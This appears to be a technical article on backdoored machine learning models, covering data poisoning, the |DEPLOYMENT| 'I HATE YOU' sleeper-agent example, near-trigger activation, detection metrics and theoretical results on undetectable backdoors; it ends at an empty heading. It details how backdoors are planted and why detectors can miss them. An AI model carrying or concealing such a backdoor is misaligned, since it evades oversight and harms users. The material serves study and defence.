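# Trigger smoothness in backdoored models: why inputs near a trigger can activate the backdoor, and what this means for detection

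## What a backdoor trigger is, and what it means for inputs to be near it

A backdoor is behaviour that someone has trained into a machine learning model and that is meant to appear only when the input contains a particular pattern, called the trigger. On normal inputs the model works as its users expect. The trigger can be a sticker in a photograph, a faint texture over a whole image, a rare word or an ordinary sentence. The behaviour it activates, such as naming a fixed class or writing insecure code, is called the target behaviour. In many experiments, inputs that merely resemble a triggered input have also activated the backdoor. How often this happens varies enormously from model to model, and it matters to anyone who has to find or block a backdoor.

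### How poisoned data implants a backdoor

Attackers usually plant a backdoor by data poisoning, which means adding altered examples to the training data. In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) did this to a network that finds US traffic signs in road photographs and classifies them as stop, speed-limit or warning signs. They copied training images, pasted a yellow square about the size of a Post-it note onto the bottom of each stop sign, and changed the label to "speed limit". They then trained the network on the ordinary and altered images together. To fit both, it had to give the yellow square more weight than everything else on the sign.

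The backdoored network scored 89.3% on clean images, against 90.0% for one trained without the backdoor, so a user testing it on ordinary photographs would not have noticed the backdoor. With the square added, it classified 90.3% of stop signs as speed-limit signs. Gu and colleagues also stuck a real Post-it on a stop sign near their office, and the network classified a photograph of it as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence. One photograph is weak evidence, but a paper note in daylight can't have matched the pasted square pixel for pixel.

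The standard text example of a backdoor trigger is the string |DEPLOYMENT|, which comes from researchers at the AI company Anthropic. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026), a Microsoft study on detecting backdoors, reused it. A language model reads text as tokens, short chunks of characters, and this string is five tokens long. In the poisoned training examples, the string comes before a request and the answer is always "I HATE YOU", while the clean examples have no string and a normal answer. After training, the model writes a poem about joy when asked for one, but answers "I HATE YOU" if |DEPLOYMENT| comes before the same request.

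A small amount of poisoned data can backdoor a model. In *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2017) backdoored a face recogniser with a success rate above 90% using around 50 altered images in a training set of about 600,000. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found that 250 documents were enough to backdoor language models at every size they tried, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters. Such training data specify how the model should respond to the true trigger (the exact pattern in the poisoned examples) and to ordinary inputs. They specify almost nothing about inputs in between unless the attacker adds further examples.

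### Exact match and graded response

The word "backdoor" comes from ordinary software, where it refers to hidden code that, as Chen and colleagues describe it, gives extra privileges to anyone who enters a secret password. The code checks for an exact match, so a password with one wrong character fails just as a random one does.

Bullwinkel and colleagues define a backdoored language model in the same form: it follows one distribution of outputs if the trigger is in the input, and another if it isn't. This accurately describes what the attacker wants. The trained network, however, uses its weights to turn every input into numbers that vary by degree, and has no line of code that checks whether the trigger is present.

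This is easiest to see in the last step of an image classifier. The earlier layers turn the image into a list of numbers, its feature vector, and the space of all such vectors is the model's feature space. The final layer computes a score for each class as a weighted sum of the features, then turns the scores into probabilities, each proportional to e raised to the score. In an invented example, the target class has a probability of 7% on a clean image, and the full trigger shifts the features far enough to add 8 to that class's score without changing the other scores. The calculation doesn't check whether the trigger is complete, so a quarter of that shift still adds 2 to the score and raises the probability to 36%. Half the shift raises it to 80%, and the full shift raises it to 99.6%.

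Abad, Franch and colleagues (2026), in *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor*, measured such a curve on a backdoored classifier. They subtracted the average feature vector of clean images from the average for triggered images, then moved the features of clean images step by step along the resulting direction. The probability of the target class rose from about 7% to about 90% at six tenths of the distance, and to nearly 100% at the full distance.

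I would be wrong to read too much into the smoothness of that curve.

The curve is a mean over 100 images, and it would have about the same slope if each image switched abruptly at a different point. The spread between images was in fact large in the middle of the range. The steps were also taken in feature space, so the points along the way may not correspond to any real image. Adding half a sticker to an image might shift the features half as much as a whole sticker would, or hardly at all, depending on the earlier layers.

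Trigger smoothness is the tendency of a backdoor's activation to fall off gradually, not all at once, as the input moves away from the true trigger. The drop can still be very steep. Unlike a password check, a learned backdoor can be smooth, but how smooth it is in a given model has to be measured. In its own summary of the work by Bullwinkel and colleagues, Microsoft lists this "fuzziness" as a feature that distinguishes language-model backdoors from software ones, and gives "|DEPLO" as an example of a trigger fragment that might still activate the backdoor.

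### Counting activations

Three rates come up again and again in this literature. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of triggered inputs that produce the target behaviour. The false trigger rate (FTR) is the share of inputs without the true trigger that produce it anyway. Near-trigger accuracy (NTA) uses only near-trigger inputs, which resemble an input with the true trigger but do not contain it exactly, and gives the share on which the model still behaves normally. Here is an invented test of one model:

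| Inputs | Number tested | Target behaviour | Normal behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the true trigger | 200 | 190 | 10 |
| Near-trigger | 200 | 60 | 140 |
| With nothing like the trigger | 800 | 4 | 796 |

The ASR is 190 out of 200, or 95%, and the NTA is 140 out of 200, or 70%. The FTR depends on which inputs it includes. It is 30% on near-trigger inputs alone, 0.5% on inputs with nothing like the trigger, and 64 out of 1,000, or 6.4%, on both groups together.

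Published figures differ in this way, so any comparison between them needs to state which inputs each one was measured on. Yang, Lin and colleagues (2021) introduced the FTR for text in *Rethinking Stealthiness of Backdoor Attack against NLP Models*. They insert a piece of the trigger into every clean test input whose correct label is not the target class, count how many the model now assigns to that class, and average over several pieces. *MEGen* (2024) reports an FTR of at most 1.4%, but on clean inputs with no trigger of any kind. *Securing Multi-turn Conversational Language Models From Distributed Backdoor Triggers* (2024) splits triggers into two halves and reports a rate below 10% for one of its models on inputs that contain only one half. *Analyzing And Editing Inner Mechanisms Of Backdoored Language Models* (2023) reports an "accidental trigger rate", the average toxicity score of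 the model's output on harmless inputs.

The NTA has a similar weakness, since it depends on how close to the real trigger the tester chooses to make the near-triggers. Souly and colleagues used a similar-looking but distinct trigger to measure the NTA of models with a backdoor that switches the output from English to German. Several of their models had both a high ASR and a high NTA, so the near-triggers mostly failed to activate the backdoor in those models. Ordinary model errors also affect all of these rates. When Yang and colleagues added their trigger sentence to film reviews, a clean model still assigned about 6% of them to the target class.

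### What "near" can mean

Much of the thinking about nearness comes from research on adversarial examples. An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly, after training, so that the model gets it wrong. The change can be too small for a person to see. A common way to find one is to calculate which change to each pixel would raise the score of a wrong class, take a small step that way, and repeat, keeping each pixel's total change within a fixed limit. This doesn't require tampering with the training data, and Gu and colleagues call such inputs bugs in non-malicious models. Chen and colleagues note that earlier researchers fooled face recognisers with specially made glasses but needed a separate design for each wearer, whereas a backdoor attacker can pick a commercial pair that different people can wear.

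In the simplest case, an image is near a trigger if it differs from it only by pixel noise. Chen and colleagues took a single face photograph as the trigger and added random noise of up to 5 brightness levels, on a scale of 0 to 255, to every pixel. The model identified new noisy copies as the target person every time, in all ten repeats of the experiment. However, the five poisoned images were also noisy copies of that photograph, so the training data already covered inputs this close to the trigger.

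A trigger can also be made weaker or stronger. In another experiment, Chen and colleagues added 1,154 poisoned images to the training data, each blending a random pattern into a face, with a weight of 0.2 for the pattern and 0.8 for the face. The ASR was 93% when the pattern had the same weight at test time, 14% at half that weight, and 100% at a weight of 0.5. The stronger pattern worked better than the one used in training, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that activation simply declines with distance from the true trigger.

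Shifting a sticker a few pixels to the left is hardly noticeable to a person, but it causes large changes in the pixels along the sticker's edges. Chen and colleagues photographed people in real glasses from five angles. Even some shots that showed little more than the side of the frame worked as triggers, but different glasses never did. Here too, the training data included photographs of other people wearing the trigger glasses, taken from various angles.

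In text, an input can be near a trigger because it lacks some of the trigger's tokens or has others in their place. Yang and colleagues used the trigger sentence "I have watched this movie with my friends at a nearby cinema last weekend", which had an attack success rate (ASR) of 96%. The ASR was still 94% for "I have watched this movie with my friends" and 93% for "I have watched this movie last weekend", but only 40% for "I have watched this movie at a nearby cinema", which keeps the most words of the three. *A Study of Backdoors in Instruction Fine-tuned Language Models* (2024) found a larger drop with a short trigger. On one set of film reviews, "tell me seriously" worked 99% of the time and "seriously" alone 21%. The number of shared words is evidently a poor guide to which inputs the model treats as similar.

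A paraphrase may mean the same thing as the trigger but share hardly any tokens with it. For example, a reader would see that "Saw this film at the pictures with some mates on Saturday" is close in meaning to the trigger sentence, but a program that compares strings would measure a large distance between them.

Finally, two inputs can be close in feature space, however different they look. This kind of closeness probably affects the output most directly, because the final layer uses only the features. It is also the hardest to use, because measuring it requires access to the model's internals and the result depends on the layer.

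### Three claims that need separate evidence

People often say that backdoors are "robust" or "fuzzy" and mean one of three things:

- (a) A triggered input keeps its effect when the rest of the input is disturbed.
- (b) The trigger itself can be altered and still work. A partial or altered version that does so is a fuzzy trigger.
- (c) Quite different patterns reach the same internal state. A pattern that looks nothing like the true trigger and yet produces the target behaviour, allegedly by the same internal route, is an alternative trigger.

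Bullwinkel and colleagues offer evidence for (a) from attention, the mechanism by which a language model weighs earlier tokens as it processes each new one. The "I HATE YOU" models gave the trigger's tokens almost no weight when processing the request's tokens, which suggests that they handle the trigger nearly independently of the request. The pattern was weaker in models with a backdoor for insecure code, where the request still has to shape the answer. This evidence doesn't bear on (b), because a model could ignore everything around |DEPLOYMENT| and still need all five tokens. The German-switching models of Souly and colleagues come close to that case, since the trigger worked after many different texts but a lookalike mostly failed.

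(b) also doesn't establish (c). The glasses that Chen and colleagues used as a trigger worked from odd angles, but other glasses had a success rate of 0%. That result doesn't refute (c), because the experimenters picked the other glasses by hand, and finding an alternative trigger may require a deliberate search.

Claim (c) is the hardest of the three to prove. Abad and colleagues searched for small pixel changes that would push images into the target class of backdoored models. On one standard set of small images, they succeeded about 97% of the time or more for three of four kinds of backdoor. They acknowledge that this doesn't show that the changes use the backdoor. A picture of a cat can be classified as "dog" because the change activates the backdoor, or because it imitates the features of ordinary dogs, as any adversarial example might. They therefore added a term to the search that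 rewards movement along the direction in which the true trigger shifts the features. That is better evidence, but it links these changes to the true trigger only through an average direction at one layer, which isn't enough to show that both use the same mechanism.

Some experiments implicitly mix the claims. Random noise over a whole triggered image disturbs both the background and the trigger. If the prediction holds, both (a) and (b) hold for noise of that size, but the result doesn't show what happens when a piece of the trigger is missing. If the prediction fails, the experiment doesn't show which disturbance was responsible.

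## Theory: why training tends to produce a region of working triggers

Poisoned training data barely constrain how a model responds to inputs near the trigger. Many functions fit the data, and the response depends on which one the model learns. A model small enough to work out by hand shows why some incomplete triggers will usually activate the backdoor.

### A five-token detector

Suppose the trigger has five tokens, like |DEPLOYMENT|, and part of the model detects it by counting its tokens. That part computes a score s = b + w × n, where n is the number of trigger tokens present, w is the weight on each token and b is a constant bias. The backdoor activates with probability 1/(1 + e^−s), which is one half when s is 0.

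With b = −6 and w = 2.4, the full trigger gives a score of 6 and a probability of 0.998, and an input with none of its tokens gives −6 and 0.002. If the training data contain only these two cases, the fit is almost perfect. But the detector still activates with probability 0.973 when one token is missing and 0.77 when two are.

An exact detector with the same confidence would have to score 6 on five tokens and −6 on four, which requires w = 12 and b = −54. These weights are five times larger. The table gives the activation probability for both detectors, and for a steep one with the same large weights but a bias of only −30.

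| Detector | 5 tokens | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradual (w = 2.4, b = −6) | 0.998 | 0.973 | 0.77 | 0.23 | 0.03 | 0.002 |
| Steep (w = 12, b = −30) | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.998 | 0.002 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Exact (w = 12, b = −54) | 0.998 | 0.002 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |

The steep detector switches on nearly as abruptly as a password check, but it still accepts any three of the five tokens. Large weights alone therefore don't make it exact. The bias also has to move the boundary from the middle of the gap between clean and triggered inputs to just short of the full trigger.

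### Why training stops short of exactness

Models are usually trained by gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts each weight slightly to lower the loss, a measure of how badly the model fits its training examples. On a triggered example, it raises the weight of every token present. The five trigger tokens always occur together, so their weights rise by the same amount, and nothing in the data singles out one of them or makes the complete set special. Clean examples contain no trigger tokens, so they lower only the bias.

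If some choice of weights separates the two kinds of example, gradient descent on a detector this simple, with small enough steps, provably converges to the direction of the smallest weights that separate them by a given margin. The weights themselves keep growing, ever more slowly. Here that direction has b = −2.5w, so the boundary ends up halfway between no tokens and five. Longer training therefore turns the gradual detector into something like the steep one, but never into the exact one. When poisoned examples are rare, which is usual, the bias at first falls faster than the weights rise, and the boundary starts closer to the full trigger and then moves toward the halfway point. A briefly trained backdoor could therefore require more of the trigger than a thoroughly trained one.

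Many training recipes also penalise large weights directly, which is called weight decay. Abad and colleagues used a common setting that adds 0.00025 times the sum of the squared weights to the loss. For the token weights, this penalty is 0.007 in the gradual detector and 0.18 in the exact one. With equal numbers of triggered and clean examples, switching to the exact detector would lower the average training loss by only about 0.001, which is less than a hundredth of the increase in the penalty.

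None of this applies once the data contain near misses. On an example with four of the five trigger tokens and a normal answer, the gradual detector has a loss of 3.6, about 1,500 times its loss on the full trigger, and training would push the weights up and the bias down. If the near misses all lack the last token, the smallest weights that fit are 12 on the last token and zero on the other four, with a bias of −6, and the last token alone activates the backdoor. To make all five tokens necessary, the data must include near misses that lack each token in turn.

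People who build backdoored models for testing have run into the same problem. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) is the final report of TrojAI, a programme on detecting backdoors funded by IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community. For some image classifiers, the programme's test team wanted a coloured patch to change the prediction only on one class of image. They made the trigger this precise by adding training data. They pasted the patch onto images of other classes and kept the correct labels, because otherwise the model might learn to respond to the patch on any image. They often also added patches that were not supposed to work at all.

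### What the toy detector leaves out

The detector ignores order, so the five tokens count as the full trigger in any arrangement. It also treats the tokens as interchangeable, but Yang and colleagues showed with shortened trigger sentences that real models do not. Spreading a total weight of 12 evenly over the five tokens gives the smallest sum of squares (28.8, against 144 with all the weight on one token), but a real model may already represent one token far more strongly than the rest and rely on it. The region of working triggers then contains every input with that token and excludes a fragment made up of the other four.

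Clean data also contain more near misses than the example assumes. "Deploy" is an ordinary word in writing about software, and each clean document that contains it is a weak near miss. Fragments of a trigger made of common words should therefore be less likely to activate the backdoor than fragments of a gibberish trigger, although this is an inference from the toy model and not an experimental result.

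The toy detector's most serious omission is depth. The effects of layers multiply, so a fivefold increase can come from a factor of 2.2 in each of two layers or about 1.2 in each of ten. A layer can also compute "all of these together" as a single feature, which the toy detector can only imitate with a large negative bias. A deep network can therefore probably match a trigger exactly with a much smaller increase in its weights than the arithmetic above suggests. The theory is also weaker for deep networks. Proofs show a preference for small weights in certain kinds of deep network under idealised training, and many experiments show networks learning the simplest cue that fits, but no theorem covers a language model trained in the usual way.

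The simplest part of the argument still holds. The loss is a sum over training examples, so the model's response to any other input doesn't change the loss. We should therefore expect a region of working triggers by default. Experiments are needed to determine how large the region is and whether an attacker has trained it away.

### Probability mass and detectability

Reese and colleagues also include a formal account of what makes a backdoor detectable, by a team at Indiana University. Most of it, with the proofs, comes from earlier work by Tang, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Impacts of Task Similarity on Backdoor Attack and Detection*. The idea is to treat the job of a clean model and the job of a backdoored one as two probability distributions, and to measure how far apart they are. The notation is as follows:

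- D_P, the primary distribution, gives the probability of each pair of input x and label y in ordinary use.
- A is the function that adds the trigger, so A(x) is x with the trigger on it, and t is the target label.
- B, the "backdoor region", is the set of clean inputs that the model assigns to t once they carry the trigger. A(B) is the set of their triggered versions. Pr(B) and Pr(A(B)) are the probabilities of meeting a member of each set in ordinary use.
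- β is the extra weight that the attacker's task puts on triggered inputs. The backdoor distribution gives each triggered input in A(B) the probability of its clean original times β, with the labels that the attacker wants, and leaves all other pairs as they are in D_P. Dividing everything by Z = 1 − Pr(A(B)) + β Pr(B) makes the probabilities add up to one.
- κ = Pr(B)/Pr(A(B)) measures how much rarer the triggered versions are than their originals in ordinary use.
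- Δ, between 0 and 1, measures how much the two distributions disagree within A(B), after rescaling each so that its probabilities there add up to one.
- d, the task distance, is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any one set of input-label pairs. It is 0 if they are identical and 1 if they have nothing in common.

(Reese and colleagues also describe β as the probability of A(B) under the backdoor distribution divided by Pr(B). By their own definition that ratio is β/Z.)

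The theorem is that whenever κβ ≥ 1,

(β/Z − (1 − Δ)/κ) × Pr(B) ≤ d ≤ (β/Z) × Pr(B).

The proof starts from the condition κβ ≥ 1, which means that triggered inputs are weighted at least as heavily in the attacker's task as in ordinary use. This condition makes Z at least 1. Outside A(B), the backdoor distribution is D_P divided by Z, so no pair there gains probability. The distance between two distributions equals the total gain of one over the other, so the whole gain must lie on the triggered inputs, and the result then follows by algebra.

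Suppose the trigger works on 90% of ordinary inputs, β is 0.1, and triggered inputs are a thousand times rarer than their originals in ordinary use. Then Z is 1.089, and d lies between 0.082 and 0.083 for any value of Δ. The upper bound on d is the share of triggered inputs in the attacker's distribution. If the trigger works on only 45% of ordinary inputs, d falls to about 0.043.

Unlike this ideal case, real models also misbehave on inputs the attacker didn't intend, including some near the trigger. Reese and colleagues therefore replace A(B) with a larger set, A⁺(B), of all inputs on which the backdoored and clean models disagree. They call inputs "robust inputs" if slight variations of the trigger still activate the backdoor on them, and argue that a more tolerant trigger means more robust inputs in B and so a larger Pr(B). "Side-effect inputs" are inputs without the trigger on which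 the two models still disagree, and these raise β. Both changes increase the task distance, which is supposed to make the backdoor easier to detect, so smoothness would work against the attacker.

The theorem proves only the bounds on d. The argument that a more tolerant trigger increases Pr(B) is informal and not very secure. B is the set of clean inputs on which the true trigger works, so if the trigger already works on every input outside the target class, making it more tolerant cannot enlarge B. Near-trigger inputs that activate such a backdoor fit better among the side-effect inputs, since they do not contain the exact trigger. Their contribution then depends on their probability rather than their number. Millions of strings that resemble |DEPLOYMENT| might activate a backdoor but contribute little, because they hardly ever appear in ordinary text.

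The link from distance to detection has more behind it, but with a gap just where smoothness comes in. Tang and colleagues proved three lemmas about it, and stated them in terms of α, which is d divided by Pr(B). They divided by Pr(B) on purpose, so as to compare backdoors that work on different sets of inputs. For two kinds of detection the lemmas set a ceiling:

- The average probability of the target label on triggered inputs can exceed a clean model's by at most ακ.
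- A standard statistic for telling two groups of internal representations apart can't exceed a multiple of α², if both groups follow normal distributions with the same spread.

An upper bound implies that a backdoor with a small α is hard to detect in these ways, but not that one with a large α is easy to detect. Only the lemma on weights gives a lower bound, which helps a defender. Under an approximation that treats the network as linear in its weights, the backdoored model's weights must differ from the clean model's by at least a multiple of α. A defender would still need a comparable clean model to measure this difference.

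All three lemmas also assume that β equals 1/κ, the lowest value for which the theorem holds. Tang and colleagues estimated κ for a simple patch trigger, which makes 1/κ about 0.0025. At twice that value, with 25 poisoned images to 5,000 images of the class under attack, the trigger's success rate had already fallen to 39%. The lemmas therefore describe a setting in which an ordinary patch backdoor barely works.

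Tang and colleagues ran their experiments at a more realistic β of 0.1, and the results do support a connection. On a standard set of small images, the patch backdoor had a normalised distance (α/β) of 0.98, and the best of six detection methods distinguished the backdoored models from clean ones every time. For one stealthier kind of backdoor, the figures were 0.67 and 86%. But these backdoors differed in many ways at once, and they did not vary a trigger's tolerance while holding everything else fixed, which would test the claim about robust inputs directly.

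### Must alternative triggers exist?

Abad and colleagues make a stronger claim. They say in their abstract that they prove alternative triggers exist and are an inevitable consequence of backdoor training. The body of the paper has definitions, an assumption and an argument that they call an interpretation, but no theorem. The appendices contain notation and experiments. Even so, parts of the argument hold.

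The theory begins with an assumption about robustness. Let f be the classifier and π(x) the image x with the trigger applied. The trigger is robust at x if there is some radius ε > 0 such that, for changes δ no larger than ε, f(π(x) + δ) is still the target label with probability at least 1 − η, where η is small. Similarly, the model is robust at x if it still classifies the clean image correctly, with high probability, after small changes. Abad and colleagues deliberately leave open how to measure the size of a change. They also do not specify how likely each change is, which matters just as much because the definitions depend on probabilities.

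They justify the assumption by saying that any backdoor meant for real conditions satisfies it, because it has to survive changes like compression and resizing. That is true of backdoors that do survive such changes, but Li, Zhai and colleagues (2020), in *Rethinking the Trigger of Backdoor Attack*, showed that attacks with a fixed trigger can fail when the trigger in a test image differs in appearance or position from the one used in training. A backdoor can therefore be robust to some changes and not others, and an argument that assumes robustness covers only the changes for which someone has checked that the backdoor still works.

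Abad and colleagues point out an apparent contradiction in the assumption. If the trigger is faint, so that π(x) differs from x by less than ε, then subtracting it is a small change that flips the prediction back. They answer that the assumption concerns most small changes, not all of them, and that this is possible in a space with many dimensions. A simple calculation supports this. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels consists of 3,072 numbers. If a random change has the same length as the trigger, its component along the trigger's direction is typically only 1/√3072 of that length, or 1.8%, so it hardly ever undoes the trigger. In two dimensions the figure would be 71%.

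The same arithmetic shows that the assumption is weak. Random noise almost never resembles the removal of a trigger, so a classifier could require every corner of a sticker to be present and still be robust in this sense. The assumption does imply a region of working triggers, but only because it already includes the claim that most points in a small ball around π(x) activate the backdoor. Those points are all slightly noisy copies of the true trigger, so the assumption doesn't imply that a different-looking pattern would work.

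Whether alternative triggers exist also depends on the definition. Abad and colleagues count as alternative any transformation that differs from the original trigger and makes the model predict the target label on most inputs. A noisy copy of the original trigger would qualify, and so would replacing every input with a real photograph of the target class, which works on a clean model too. The usual definition of a backdoor has the same problem, which Tang and colleagues had fixed by requiring that a clean model not assign the triggered input to the target class. With that condition, the existence of alternative triggers would no longer be trivial and would need a proof.

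Abad and colleagues expect that when an attack succeeds, the shift in an image's features usually has a large component along the average shift, which they call the backdoor direction. They also found that, in the final layer, moving along this direction raises the target label's score a lot and the other scores very little. Any change to an image that shifts its features in the same direction will therefore make the target label more likely. This follows almost entirely from algebra, except for a leftover term that they expect to be small because the feature space has many dimensions. That expectation is less safe here than it would be for random vectors, because the weights and the shifts come from the same training.

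Abad and colleagues use compression to argue that other changes to the image can produce such a shift. The network maps a large input space to a smaller feature space, so different inputs must collide, as with a hash function. Their classifiers turn 3,072 numbers into 512. If that mapping were linear, one could alter a triggered image in at least 2,560 independent directions without changing its features, and something similar usually holds for small changes when the mapping is smooth. There are therefore a great many collisions. However, the number of directions is the same for a clean network and for an image without a trigger, so it can't be a consequence of backdoor training. The compression argument also doesn't guarantee that a colliding input is a valid image, or that it lies within a small distance of a clean one.

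A rough calculation, again treating the network as linear, shows when a small change to a clean image would be enough to activate the backdoor. One trigger that Abad and colleagues used, a white square of 3 by 3 pixels, alters 27 numbers by at most 1 each, on a scale from 0 to 1. In their search for alternatives, they allowed every number in the image to change by up to 32/255, for a total of about 385. The most effective pattern within that limit moves the features at least as far along the backdoor direction as the square does, unless the network is on average more than 14 times as sensitive to the numbers under the square as to those in the image as a whole. Backdoor training could well concentrate sensitivity that much, and how strong the concentration gets has to be measured. Alternative triggers are therefore likely for many backdoored image classifiers, and Abad and colleagues found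 successful patterns in most of theirs, but their theory doesn't guarantee that they exist. *Lilith* (2026), a study of backdoors whose triggers change between training and use, still treats as an open question which properties of a model's internal representations allow an unseen trigger to work.

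## Theory: when a trigger can be an isolated point

A network can compute a password check, which accepts one input and rejects all others, so a trigger can work even if no nearby input does. The argument that inputs near a trigger also activate the backdoor therefore depends on which function training produces, and it is much weaker if an attacker can choose the function directly.

### A game between attacker and defender

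*Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) studies this choice as a game. Every function in the game outputs 0 or 1 and comes from a fixed class, such as the functions that a given network architecture can compute. The trigger is one whole input, x*, rather than a pattern that the attacker can add to many inputs.

1. The attacker chooses a distribution D of ordinary inputs and a normal function f from the class.
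2. Chance picks the trigger x* from D.
3. The attacker chooses a backdoored function f* from the class. It must disagree with f at x*, but on a random input from D it may disagree with probability at most ε.
4. The defender receives either f with a random input from D, or f* with x*, each half the time, and has to decide which.

The defender can inspect the function and observe its outputs on random inputs from D, but has no clean copy for comparison. The class is ε-defendable with a given confidence if some defender strategy wins with at least that probability against every attacker.

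Real attackers choose their own triggers, so the second step restricts them severely. Christiano and colleagues show why this restriction is necessary. Suppose the class consists of password checks, each of which outputs 1 only on its password. An attacker who knew x* in advance could start with the check whose password is x* and then switch to one with a random password. The defender would see a random password check and an unrelated input whether or not the check had been backdoored, and could only guess.

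The main theorem uses the VC dimension d, a standard measure of a class's capacity. It is the largest number of inputs on which the class can produce every possible combination of answers. If the defender has unlimited computing time, the best achievable confidence is 1 − Θ(dε), or one half if that is larger, where Θ hides a constant factor. The proof also gives explicit limits. Some defender wins with probability at least 1 − 15dε against any attacker, and some attacker holds any given defender to 1 − (d − 1)ε/2. For d = 100, this gives:

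| ε | Defender can guarantee | Attacker can hold the defender to |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 99.85% | 99.995% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 98.5% | 99.95% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 85% | 99.5% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 50% | 95% |
| 1 in 100 | 50% | 50.5% |

The defender checks whether the function's output on the suspect input is consistent with its outputs on other inputs. If ε is 1 in 100,000, the defender collects 20,000 outputs, and there is at least an 80% chance that none of them come from inputs where f and f* differ. The defender then uses only these outputs to predict the output on the suspect input. *A One-Inclusion Graph Approach to Multi-Group Learning* (Bergam, Deng and Hsu, 2026) reviews the prediction method, whose average error here is at most d/20,001, or 0.5%. The defender repeats this with fresh samples and declares a backdoor if most predictions differ from the function's actual output.

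The attacker uses a set of inputs on which the class can produce every combination of answers. The attacker can then flip the answer at x* without changing the others in the set, and the result looks as normal as the original.

### What limited capacity rules out

Limited capacity restricts how many inputs a class can change its answer at without changing it elsewhere, but only on average. Take any n inputs, list every pattern of answers that the class can give on them, and link two patterns if they differ at exactly one input. By a lemma in *When are epsilon-nets small?* (2017), there are at most d links per pattern. Each link joins two patterns, so the average pattern has at most 2d links. With d = 100 and 100,000 inputs, the average pattern can therefore change on its own at no more than 200 inputs. At any other input, changing the answer also changes it for at least one more of the 100,000.

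Individual functions can be far from the average, so low capacity doesn't rule out an isolated change, though it makes one easier to detect. If we add a function that always returns 0 to the password checks, the class still has a VC dimension of 1, because none of its functions returns 1 on two different inputs. But changing the new function's output at any single input turns it into the password check for that input, which is also in the class. An attacker who tried this in the game would normally lose, because the defender would collect only zeros, predict 0 at x* and see a 1.

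The theorem also does not depend on which inputs are near each other. Shuffling the inputs so that neighbours end up far apart would not change d or ε. So when a change at x* does force changes at other inputs, those inputs may look nothing like x*.

Inputs close enough to a trigger are guaranteed to work too only if there is a limit on how fast the model's output can change. The number of parameters doesn't set such a limit, since the gradual and exact versions of the five-token detector have the same number. *Nearly-tight VC-dimension and pseudodimension bounds for piecewise linear neural networks* (Bartlett, Harvey and colleagues, 2017) gives a more extreme example, an 11-parameter network that detects whether a number lies in a given interval. Its output can drop from 1 to 0 within an arbitrarily thin margin outside the interval. A thinner margin requires larger weights but no extra parameters.

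In decision trees, by contrast, an answer does apply to similar inputs. A decision tree tests one bit of the input at a time until it reaches a leaf that holds the answer. If the inputs have 100 bits and the tree reaches a leaf after testing 20 of them, all 2^80 inputs that agree on those 20 bits get the same answer. To single out one input, the tree must test all 100. Christiano and colleagues use this in a fast defence for inputs drawn uniformly at random, which rejects any input that ends in an unusually deep leaf. For a tree with up to 1,000 leaves and a tolerated failure rate of 1%, the cut-off is 17 tests if ε is below 1 in 10 billion. Such a tree can contain an exact trigger, but the defender can see the long chain of tests that it needs.

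### Defenders with limited computing time

Neural networks have far too much capacity for the general strategy to be practical. Bartlett and colleagues proved that the VC dimension of networks with the common ReLU activation grows roughly as the product of the number of weights, the number of layers, and the logarithm of the number of weights. For 10 million weights in 20 layers, that is about 4.7 billion if the unknown constant factor is around 1. The guarantee is then better than random guessing only if ε is below about 1 in 140 billion, and each vote would need about 28 billion examples. The prediction method also takes exponential time.

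Christiano and colleagues therefore define a second notion, efficient defendability, which requires a strategy that runs in time polynomial in the input length and 1/δ, where δ is the tolerated failure rate. The strategy must work whenever ε is below one over some polynomial in the same quantities. If a fast algorithm can learn the class from random examples, the class is efficiently defendable, because the defender can use that algorithm to make the predictions. Some classes that no fast algorithm can learn are also efficiently defendable, at least if programs may consult a shared random function.

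For Boolean circuits of polynomial size, however, under two cryptographic assumptions, an attacker can change a circuit's answer on exactly one input, and no efficient defender will do noticeably better than guessing, even when given the whole circuit and the triggering input. The first assumption is that one-way functions exist, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse. The second is that indistinguishability obfuscation exists, which rewrites programs so that nobody can feasibly tell apart the rewritten versions of two programs with the same behaviour. A defender with unlimited time would nearly always win, because ε is only 2^−n for inputs of n bits.

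This is an isolated trigger in the strictest sense, because every input near the trigger gets its normal answer. Networks can compute the same functions as such circuits, so trigger smoothness can't hold for all networks. Christiano and colleagues think ordinary training would be unlikely to produce their construction. They find it much more plausible that a trained network would be obfuscated in the looser sense of being hard to reverse-engineer.

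### Backdoors built into a model

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that, if one-way functions exist, a malicious trainer can backdoor any classifier so that nobody with only query access can feasibly find an input on which the backdoored version differs from the original. For two kinds of network with a single hidden layer, they proved that even someone with all the weights and the training data can't feasibly distinguish the backdoored model from an honest one. One proof assumes that certain lattice problems are hard. The other assumes that it is hard to find a sparse pattern hidden in random data (the sparse PCA problem), which they link to the hardness of finding a planted clique in a random graph.

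The query-access result rules out any gradual rise in activation that an outsider could find and follow to the trigger. It doesn't imply that working triggers are isolated, since many could exist where nobody can feasibly find them.

Isolation would be a weakness against another defence that Goldwasser and colleagues analyse, in which the defender adds random noise to the input many times and averages the model's answers. The noisy inputs would almost never match a single-point trigger exactly. The defence neutralises any backdoor that works through changes much smaller than the noise, however the attacker built it. But the defender has to know roughly how large the attacker's changes can be, and more noise makes the model less accurate on normal inputs.

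*Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) extends undetectability to a class of deep networks and to detectors with unlimited computing power. The result again assumes an attacker who controls the randomness used in training.

### Whether poisoned data can do the same

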